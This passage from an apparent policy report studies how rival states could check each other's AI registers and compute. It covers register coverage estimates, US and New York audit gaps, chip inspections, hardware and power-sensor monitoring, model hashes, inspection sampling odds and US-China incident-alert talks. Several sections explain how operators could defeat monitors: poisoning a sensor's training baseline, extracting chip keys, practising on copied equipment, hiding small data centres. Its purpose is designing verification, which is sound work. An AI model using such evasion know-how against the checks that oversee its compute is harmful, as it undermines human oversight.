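About 415 services would be missing, though sampling error alone makes this figure rough. With a sample of 200, the true coverage could plausibly be from 69 to 81 per cent, which puts the total number of services between about 1,540 and 1,800.

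The calculation also depends on several assumptions, each doubtful for AI registers. Both lists must cover the same kind of service at the same date. The CAC's total appears to include services that have closed, which an analyst searching today's app stores would not find. If 100 of the 1,245 had closed, the estimate for live services would fall to about 1,530, but coverage would still be 75 per cent.

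The matches have to be right. If 20 of the 50 unmatched services were on the list under a subsidiary's name, coverage would be 85 per cent and the total about 1,465. The unmatched services must also be ones that should have been filed, or the analyst will count legally exempt services as missing.

Being on the register must not affect a service's chance of being on the second list, so app stores are a poor source for that list. If a store refused apps without a filing number, nearly every app in it would match and the register would look almost complete, even if many unregistered services reached users by other routes.

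Prominence causes a similar error. Well-known services are more likely to be on the register, because the regulator has heard of them, and more likely to be on the analyst's list for the same reason. Say that 150 of the 200 services found were well known and 135 of those were on the register (90 per cent), while only 15 of the 50 obscure ones were (30 per cent). The total number of matches is still 150. But if 900 of the register's entries are well-known services and 345 are obscure, the analyst should estimate each group separately:

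900 / 0.9 + 345 / 0.3 = 1,000 + 1,150 = 2,150

Coverage is now 58 per cent instead of 75. Splitting the lists like this helps only if the analyst has found enough obscure services to estimate the share that match. With 15 matches out of 50, that estimate is very uncertain.

Refinements of this kind cannot reveal a category of systems that is kept off both lists. If China had 300 military systems that appeared neither on the register nor in any public source, the analyst would get the same answer as if it had none.

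Something like this seems to have happened in New York. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found 19 bias reports in the first month of the hiring law, and its collection was largely identical to one that civil society groups assembled later. By the arithmetic above, two lists that agree so closely should together contain nearly every report, which may well be true of the published ones. But both searches covered the public web, so they could not have found unpublished reports, and bias auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

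### Federal inventories in the United States

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the best-known audit of a public AI record, though its figures are now out of date. GAO examined 23 civilian agencies. Twenty had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI between them, and three said they had none. GAO compared the inventories with the government's own instructions. Five agencies had given complete information for every entry, while the other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not saying whether a system was in use or only planned. Two inventories included items that the agencies later decided were not AI.

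GAO could also question officials, but a foreign analyst could repeat much of this check remotely by counting the blanks in the officially required fields. This would test the existing entries but would reveal little about any that are missing.

Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, but their entries still had gaps. Brookings found that over 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some required information about how the agency was managing the risks. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences, such as refusing someone a benefit.

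Brookings also tried to follow entries from one year to the next. Some agencies had not given their entries lasting identification numbers, so it had to match entries by agency and name, and it matched a little over 1,000. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Only eight matched uses gained such a label in 2025.

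A change in the rule could explain some of what looks like selection here. The Biden administration asked agencies to flag AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, and the Trump administration narrowed this to AI that was the principal basis for the outcome. An agency that applied both rules honestly would have removed some labels, and more than half of the downgrades cited the new wording. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that the new wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Several agencies also changed their inventories around April 2026, when they had to bring high-impact uses into line with the risk rules or stop using them, and some removed the high-impact label. The timing is suspicious, but the deadline would also have given honest officials a reason to finally read the definition closely.

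NASA's figures suggest that an AI inventory can grow even when the use of AI barely changes. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which accounted for more than a quarter of the increase across the government. A spokeswoman said that NASA's use had not changed much and that it had started to include research projects. If she is right, the 2024 inventory listed only about 4 per cent of the uses that NASA would have counted under its 2025 approach, and a reader could not have learned this from the 2024 entries.

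The Small Business Administration published no inventory until March 2026, although the requirements date back to 2020. Its officials told GAO that they could not work out why, and blamed missing documentation and staff turnover (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that in 2024 Senator Joni Ernst asked why the agency had not reported certain uses when it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in its loan programmes. She found the gap without inside access, by comparing the agency's public statements with its empty record.

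### Employers under New York's hiring law

Wright and colleagues designed their study around what a job applicant could find. They trained 155 students at Cornell University and had them search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 bias reports and 13 of the notices that employers must also give applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (5 per cent) had posted a report.

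The 95 per cent without a report were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two firms with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each firm decides for itself whether the law applies. A firm with no report might use no such tool, be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have withheld a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

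They also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied reports that the students had missed. There were only two such cases, but they show that trained people with half an hour to search can overlook a document that is there.

The published reports were very favourable. Each gives impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios were that low, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the study began, and it survives because someone else had archived it. The law sets no pass mark, so a low ratio breaks no city rule, but a rejected applicant could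 use it in a federal discrimination case. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably prefer the city's fine to publishing a low ratio.

By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one of these reports, although more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. Much of that software probably falls outside the law, so the gap overstates how many companies are evading it.

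A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, in December 2025, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential ones. When the state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75 per cent of the calls. A foreign reader who took the city's single finding as evidence of good compliance would have been badly misled, even though there was no sign that the city acted in bad faith. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

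The city keeps a separate record of the AI that its own agencies use. In 2026 the Comptroller found that this record was still incomplete and depended on agencies to report their own use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools, which can be true even if the list is incomplete.

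### Britain's transparency records

Britain's register was very short for years. It held only 33 records in January 2025, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts, which warned that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. By April 2026 it held 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website.

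The article adds that the government kept a promise to publish, by the end of 2025, records for all the tools within the rules that departments had identified as of March that year. Governments rarely claim that their AI records are complete. This claim covers only tools that departments had identified, so a tool that nobody had thought to report would not disprove it. It also excludes the public bodies attached to departments and anything adopted after March 2025. An outsider could test the claim by collecting government AI contracts from procurement notices and looking for a record of each.

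The Australian research centre ADM+S tried a simpler check and ran into the same problem as in New York. It looked for the AI transparency statements that federal bodies have had to publish since February 2025, and found none for 30 bodies that seemed to fall under the policy (*Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). However, the agency in charge of the policy considers some of those bodies exempt (Region, 2026).

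### Neglect or selection

Once the analyst has a list of gaps, the pattern among them can suggest whether officials were careless or were choosing what to show.

| What to look at | Suggests neglect | Suggests selection |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries are missing | Flattering and embarrassing ones alike | Mostly those with bad results or sensitive uses |
| When entries vanish | During a website move or a change of staff | Soon after a failed test, an accident or a press report |
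| The product after its entry has gone | Withdrawn as well | Still in use |
| Changes of category under an unchanged rule | In both directions | Nearly all towards less scrutiny |
| Reaction when someone points out a gap | Officials fix it and look for others like it | Officials fix that entry only, or change their explanation |
| What officials knew | No sign that they had the information | They held a fuller list or mentioned the system elsewhere |

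Real cases are rarely clear examples of only selection or only neglect. The Small Business Administration kept an internal list in 2024 without publishing it and talked publicly about its fraud detection, which suggests selection. But it published nothing, flattering or otherwise, and it accepted GAO's recommendation, so neglect seems more likely. The New York bias reports point more clearly to selection, because interviews with auditors revealed unpublished audits that the public record could not show.

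When only a few entries are missing, an analyst often cannot tell whether officials withheld them or lost them by accident. If half of all systems had bad results and officials lost entries at random, two missing entries would both record bad results in one case out of four. With five missing entries, the chance that all of them record bad results falls to one in 32. The analyst can calculate these odds only after learning from another source what the missing entries would have contained.

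Gaps left by neglect can also look deliberate. The riskiest systems usually need the most paperwork, so an overworked office will leave the most gaps in the entries that a rival most wants to read. Overwork could explain the missing risk information in the American inventory, but agencies may also have done no risk assessment, or done one and disliked the result. Each explanation would produce the same blank field, and only someone with access to the files could tell which is true.

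A government can deliberately neglect a register so that it stays incomplete. If ministers give the registry two clerks and no power to demand answers, the clerks will miss a great deal without anyone telling them what to miss. Their errors will look random and they will explain them honestly, so an outsider who studies only the register cannot tell whether the ministers were saving money or preferred not to know.

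## Inspections and technical checks on declared AI systems

To confirm an entry in a register, a rival needs evidence from the place where the AI system runs. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried an SS-20, a type of missile the treaty banned.

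Inspectors at the gate of an AI laboratory would learn very little, because a model is a file and an employee can send a copy abroad over a network. The developer can also change the model's abilities by retraining it or connecting it to new tools the week after the regulator accepts the filing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still work largely with protocols from 1997. Those inspectors also have an easier judgement to make, since the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same computers can train both a medical model and a cyber weapon.

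Most proposals start by counting chips rather than models. AI chips are expensive physical objects, and a developer needs thousands of them for months to train a leading model. Baker and colleagues considered tracking other resources, but electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space to find. An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), was fairly optimistic about counting chips. It concluded that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that states had managed with nuclear weapons. This preparation included developing affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial first inspection system that governments could expand quickly.

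### From a declaration to a site visit

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and says they run only a chatbot listed in its public register. Under Baker and colleagues' framework, a rival would have to confirm that the chips run that chatbot, that the chatbot meets the agreed rules, that the chips do nothing else, and that the state has no other large data centre.

The state would first declare who owns the chips and where they are, much as the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. It would also have to declare what the chips do, and support that declaration with model weights, training data and code. To keep this material secret, Baker and colleagues want states to use technology that lets a rival test it without reading it.

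Negotiators would have to decide how small a site must be to be exempt from the rules. Baker and colleagues deal with thousands of chips. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. A low threshold leaves less room to cheat but covers many more buildings, including some owned by universities and ordinary businesses.

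Inspectors could visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to detect any being removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of possible methods, judged that states could start such visits immediately if they agreed to give access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also check the building against its plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

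A less intrusive method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The timing test depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make a different computer answer in the chip's place.

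### Six ways to learn what the chips are doing

Counting 10,000 chips in a data centre would confirm its size but not that it only runs a chatbot. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to check what the chips are used for.

| Layer | What a rival would learn from it | What exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A signed record of each job | Commercial versions | A capable state could probably break them |
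| Network taps | What data passed between machines | Designs and a pilot | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared work | Laboratory experiments | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Precedents in other fields | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Precedents in other fields | Some people lie well |
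| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can find | Already in use | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Features built into the chips would give the most precise evidence. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could log and sign every job. But the chip's owner controls the building that houses it and has a strong motive to tamper with it. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If existing chips turned out to be insecure, states might have to replace them, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

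Separate devices avoid some of this difficulty because engineers can add them to existing machines and design them only for security. One such device, a network tap, records data passing between computers. Inspectors later choose some of the recorded jobs at random and rerun them on a computer that both sides trust. If the state declared that a chatbot gave a certain answer to a question, the same model should give nearly the same answer when the question is rerun.

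Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what the chips can do by giving each group of 128 chips fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

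The last three layers depend on people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a violation on that scale would be hard to hide from every employee. Under a whistleblower programme, staff could privately read part of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. A state could respond by giving the secret work to a small, closely watched team, and AI that automates engineering would make this more practical. An engineer who told a rival's inspectors about a secret military project might also face prosecution at home.

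States could start with inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes, but most of the technical methods are further off. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research. Their most hopeful estimate was for one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and checks the chip's work. They thought engineers could design and test this version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and developers in 2026 still describe only pilots and test rigs.

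These methods suit large data centres better than weapons. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the promise to keep humans involved in major military operations will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). *AI Verification*, an older paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting only the part of a weapon that controls the use of force, which it calls a "verification zone". Inspectors would only have to establish that no AI controls this part, and could ignore a drone's navigation and camera, for example. Because the owner could install different software later, CSET also proposes tools to show that the system still complies.

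### A fingerprint for one exact model

A register entry usually gives a model's name, but a company can change the model and keep the name. The entry could identify one exact version if it also included a cryptographic hash, a short number that anyone with the model's file can calculate using a public formula.

1. The company runs the file containing the model's weights through a standard formula such as SHA-256. The result is a number that people usually write as 64 letters and digits.
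2. The regulator publishes this number in the entry, with the date.
3. A year later, an inspector at the data centre runs the same formula on the file that the company says it is using.
4. If the two numbers match, the file is the one the company registered. If even one weight has changed, the numbers will be completely different.

Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a model from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. An inspector can therefore check whether a model matches its declared hash without taking away the weights. If DeepSeek's single entry in the Chinese list had included a hash for each model it covered, a reader could at least have counted the models.

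A plain hash can reveal which model a company is using if that model is publicly downloadable, because a rival can hash the model it suspects and compare the two hashes. The company can prevent this by including a secret random number in the calculation, which turns the hash into a cryptographic commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must reveal nothing about the model (hiding) and must prevent the company from later passing off a different model as the one it committed to (binding). The company should also commit before it sees any test questions, or it could train the model on them first.

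A match proves much less than it may seem to:

- The model could be dangerous, or the regulator might never have tested it.
- The registered file could be sitting on a disk while the servers answer users with another model.
- The company could have ten more models that it never registered.
- The same weights can behave very differently with new instructions, filters or tools, which the hash of the weights does not cover.

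*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which a protected part of the computer signs a statement linking the model's hash to a particular input and output. The statement would show which model produced the output, provided that nobody had broken the protected part. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes commitments throughout training, so that an inspector could later challenge individual steps and check how the company made the model.

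A mismatch between a system's hash and the one on record does not prove cheating, because an honest company that updates its chatbot every month will produce a new hash each time. The comparison is informative only if the rules require a new entry in the record for every update.

### What random inspections can find

Suppose a state declares 100 data centres and has falsely described five of them, for example by calling a training site a chatbot service. A rival may inspect 18 a year, the same number as under New START, and picks them at random. Inspectors will leave 82 sites unvisited, so the first false site escapes with probability 82/100. If it does, 81 of the remaining 99 places are still unvisited, and so on. The chance that all five escape is:

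(82/100) × (81/99) × (80/98) × (79/97) × (78/96) = 0.36

If five site descriptions are false and the rival chooses 18 sites at random to inspect in a year, its inspectors visit at least one of the five with probability 0.64. If the same five descriptions stay false for three years and the rival makes a fresh random choice each year, the probability rises to 0.95. Doubling the inspections to 36 a year would raise the one-year probability from 0.64 to 0.90.

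The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a false description. They could count missiles, but a room of chips looks the same whatever the chips are doing.

| What the state has done | Chance that 18 inspections expose it |
|---|---|
| Described 5 of 100 declared sites falsely | 0.64 |
| The same, but inspectors notice only half the time | 0.38 |
| Described 1 of 100 declared sites falsely | 0.18 |
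| Left 5 sites off the list | 0 |

Checks on individual jobs inside a data centre can be much more thorough, because computers can do most of the checking. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if a state misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so a busy data centre needs about as many checks as a quiet one.

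Neither kind of sampling can find a data centre the state left off its list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges this limit for checks on chip use. Under an agreement, rivals would probably know about the large sites, but a cheating state might train models in small secret ones.

Smaller hidden sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is trying to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling plant looks too large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

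That limit rests on one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tried to hide a site would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that searchers can't rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s with full confidence.

### Pilots and experiments in 2025 and 2026

For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned to recognize the declared work, which was running a language model and sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

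This is a strong result for one chip, but false alarms could be a problem at scale. If every chip in the 10,000-chip data centre had its own sensor and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although Kimpson's recordings are too short to measure the rate precisely. The model was also tiny by current standards, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat this detector. The experiment also left out a disguise under which, according to Kimpson, an earlier detector caught only 43 per cent of training.

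The experiment also shows how an operator could corrupt the check at the start. The program has to learn from recordings of honest work on the operator's own chip. If the operator secretly trains a model during those recordings, the program may accept training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and later test the sensor with work they know to be training. Until the sensor has passed such a test, the absence of an alarm does not show that no training took place.

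Companies are building larger trials. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. The published failures will be especially useful because both firms would benefit from a market for verification. The UK's AI Security Institute has also run confidential safety tests on protected hardware, in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group.

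Researchers from the rival states have begun to study such checks together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), by Chinese, American and other authors, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on them.

### Espionage, cost and evasion

A device that monitors all the traffic in a data centre would also be very useful for spying. This is the trade-off between transparency and security again, and the usual response is that a rival can check a result without seeing the data behind it. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the rival receives only hashes of the traffic. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything that goes out, so the host can confirm that only the hashes are leaving.

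This reply is convincing about the data but less so about the people and buildings, because inspectors would still walk through the site and see how the host had arranged and protected it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own treaty.

Equipment costs look easier to manage. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a target of less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. These figures are targets rather than prices from a working system. Baker and colleagues warn that precise checks might need a device for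 every chip, or millions in all, though one per rack would be enough if states accepted larger errors.

Expert staff may be harder to afford. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Automated checks would reduce the number of experts an inspectorate needs, but it would still need some who understand the systems well enough to detect cheating.

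Critics also point out that a determined state will look for a way around any check. Cankaya replies that a single detection is enough to expose cheating, so the state has to evade inspectors every time. However, the state could build a copy of the monitoring equipment, practise on it in private, and then use only the tricks that had worked reliably.

The best way to counter hidden data centres is probably to track chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If inspectors could track every new chip from these suppliers, a state would struggle to equip a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest similar monitoring of production for FlexHEG devices, with intensive tests on perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had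 tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, according to *Part III* of a series on the technology (Aarne and Petrie, 2025).

Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would still be unaccounted for. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs for a given result, so a hidden stock too small to matter today could matter in a few years.

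## Designing an exchange of AI records between rival states

Inspectors can check only what a state has declared, and neither the United States nor China declares its AI systems to the other. Negotiators could start with the AI filings China publishes and the AI database the EU is building. But both records lack most of the features that let a rival catch a false entry under New START.

| | China's generative AI filings | EU high-risk database (due in 2027) | New START (2011–2026) |
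|---|---|---|---|
| Unit declared | An AI service for the public | An AI system for a listed high-risk use | A single missile, launcher or heavy bomber |
| Identifier | A filing number, which may cover several versions of a model | Trade name and any other reference | For a missile, a permanent number on its body |
| Update interval | New entries every month or two; changes to old ones rarely appear | No fixed date; companies must keep entries current | Every six months, with notifications in between |
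| Who attests | The company | The company, in a signed declaration | The government |
| Penalty for an error | Loss of the filing; small fines for false papers under the algorithm rules | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for evading the rules | No fine; the other side could protest, withhold its own data or leave |
| Other state's right to check | None | None | 18 inspections a year, plus satellites |
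| Forum for disputes | None between states | None with outside states | The Bilateral Consultative Commission |
| Military coverage | None | None for purely military systems | Long-range nuclear forces |

Under the Chinese and European rules, companies are accountable only to their own regulators. The easiest fix would be for the government to sign the list and send it to the other state on a fixed date, which would make it a declaration. A right to check the declaration and a forum for disputes would take much longer to negotiate.

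The two states would also have to decide how to penalize missing data. Under New START, each government could respond to missing data by withholding its own. This would work less well between the United States and China, because they do not keep comparable records. China already has a list of 1,245 filed services it could send. The United States has an inventory of the AI its federal agencies use but no public register of the AI that American companies sell, so it would have little comparable data to send or withhold.

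### Six steps, in order of difficulty

Most ideas for such an exchange come from work on confidence-building measures. The CNAS paper of 2021 and Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) dealt mainly with states. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on the large models that private companies build. Its participants discussed hotlines, incident sharing, joint exercises and system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. Miotto examined whether the Vienna Document could cover military AI.

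| Step | Main benefit | Main cost | Who has proposed or tried something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated briefings on existing registers | Fewer misreadings of terms and exemptions | Officials' time; the briefing may be propaganda | OSCE members, with the lists of cyber terms that Puscas describes |
| Lists of contact points | A call reaches someone with authority | Staff on duty day and night | The 2023 workshop (hotlines) |
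| Common template | Comparable figures | A long argument over what to count | The 2023 workshop (system cards); members of the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Incident notification | An accident is less likely to look like an attack | Admitting failures and revealing weaknesses | CNAS; the 2023 workshop; the United States in September 2026 |
| Confidential annex | Covers systems that public registers omit | A leak could give an enemy a list of targets | Baker and colleagues, who start from declarations of chips |
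| Visits | Evidence that the host does not fully control | Access that also helps a spy | Vienna Document members; Baker and colleagues |

A briefing is useful if the other side may send questions in advance. American officials could ask the CAC how many generative AI applications it sent back for changes last year, and whether one filing number covers later versions of a model. The answers might settle the disagreement between Sheehan and Zhang over whether the filing is really a licence. Chinese officials could ask whether the Pentagon has replaced its directive on autonomous weapons, and whether a company in the American testing framework may show an unreleased model to a foreign government. The answers would be unverified, but a specific false answer is riskier than a vague one because somebody may later disprove it.

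This step is also close to what the two governments already say they want. In a speech on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

**Contact points.** In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, cite the case as an example of the two countries' patchy record with direct lines. They quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who recommends designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Sun argues that the two sides need only acknowledge that both are vulnerable, and do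 not need to establish strategic trust first.

A desk with one person on duty at all hours needs about five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. That is a small expense for either state. Choosing the desk is harder. A useful list would include each office's powers, such as ordering a company to stop a model or speaking for the armed forces, and a shared phone number instead of the names of officers whom a rival might try to recruit. Each side could place a few unannounced test calls a year. The caller would know within minutes whether anyone had answered, so staffing is one of the few parts of an exchange that the recipient can check alone.

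The company that built the model may know more than any official. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal did not involve the private sector. At a minimum, each government desk would need its own list of phone numbers for reaching the large developers at night.

**A common template.** Suppose a company sells a public chatbot and an app that marks school exams, both built on the same model, and its engineers use a third product to write code. If the company sold the chatbot and the exam app in China, both would probably appear on the CAC's lists. In Europe, only the exam app would belong in the high-risk database. The American inventory would include none of the three unless a federal agency used one. A reader who counted the entries in each record would learn almost nothing about which place had more AI.

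Negotiators would have to choose what each entry describes, such as a model or a service. A model is probably better, because a company can put one model into dozens of services. The entry could include a hash of the model file to tell versions apart. The form should also show why a field is blank: the state has no such system, has never collected the information, or has the information but will not share it.

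The form should be short, since the biological weapons returns show that many governments struggle to complete a long one.

**Incident notification.** CNAS suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the rules that the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972 to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. The American proposal of September 2026 also covers civilian models. The parties report only what has gone wrong, so they need far less agreement about the rest of each other's AI. But in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) points out that notification works only after a problem has occurred. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

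A confidential annex could begin with totals. Each state might report how many unreleased models above an agreed size its companies have trained, and how many entries its closed registers contain. A rival would learn more about the systems it worries about from these figures than from another thousand records of chatbots.

A government reluctant to share its annex could first hand over only a cryptographic commitment to it. If a dispute arose later, the government could open the annex and prove that it had written the text before the dispute began. Until then, its secrets would be protected, but the other side would learn nothing from the annex. Even after the annex was opened, the other side could not tell from the commitment whether the text was true when it was written.

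**Visits.** The least intrusive place to visit is the regulator's office. Suppose foreign officials choose 20 services at random from those filed with the regulator and read the complete files in a supervised room. If one file in ten lacked a test report, they would have an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one such file. A regulator with a few days' warning could forge a missing report, so the visitors should name the services only on arrival, as New START inspectors did with missile sites. Visits to data centres would come much later and depend on technical checks that firms are still trying out.

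China is not a member of the OSCE, so Washington and Beijing could not rely on the Vienna Document's visits and would need an arrangement of their own.

### The US-China talks, May to December 2026

Washington and Beijing have started with incident notification, which is fourth in order of difficulty, and have published no contact list or agreed terms for it. China's foreign ministry announced in May that Trump and Xi had agreed to an AI dialogue, but Lim and Kok write that the two sides did not formalise it then.

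Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by collecting their output, a practice called distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

Twelve days later Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on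 AI and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations. The trade teams were already on their eighth round, so the AI talks gained a working channel, but a dispute over tariffs could now stop them.

When the presidents' Washington summit ended on Friday 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an incident involved an armed drone, officials might therefore have to choose between the incident channel and the military one, with no published rule about which to use.

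Berkowitz reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the two sides still used different terms in November. In the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi refers to artificial intelligence and Trump to super intelligence in the same meeting. The difference may be only branding, because Trump prefers the new term for the whole technology, but a notification form would still need one agreed definition.

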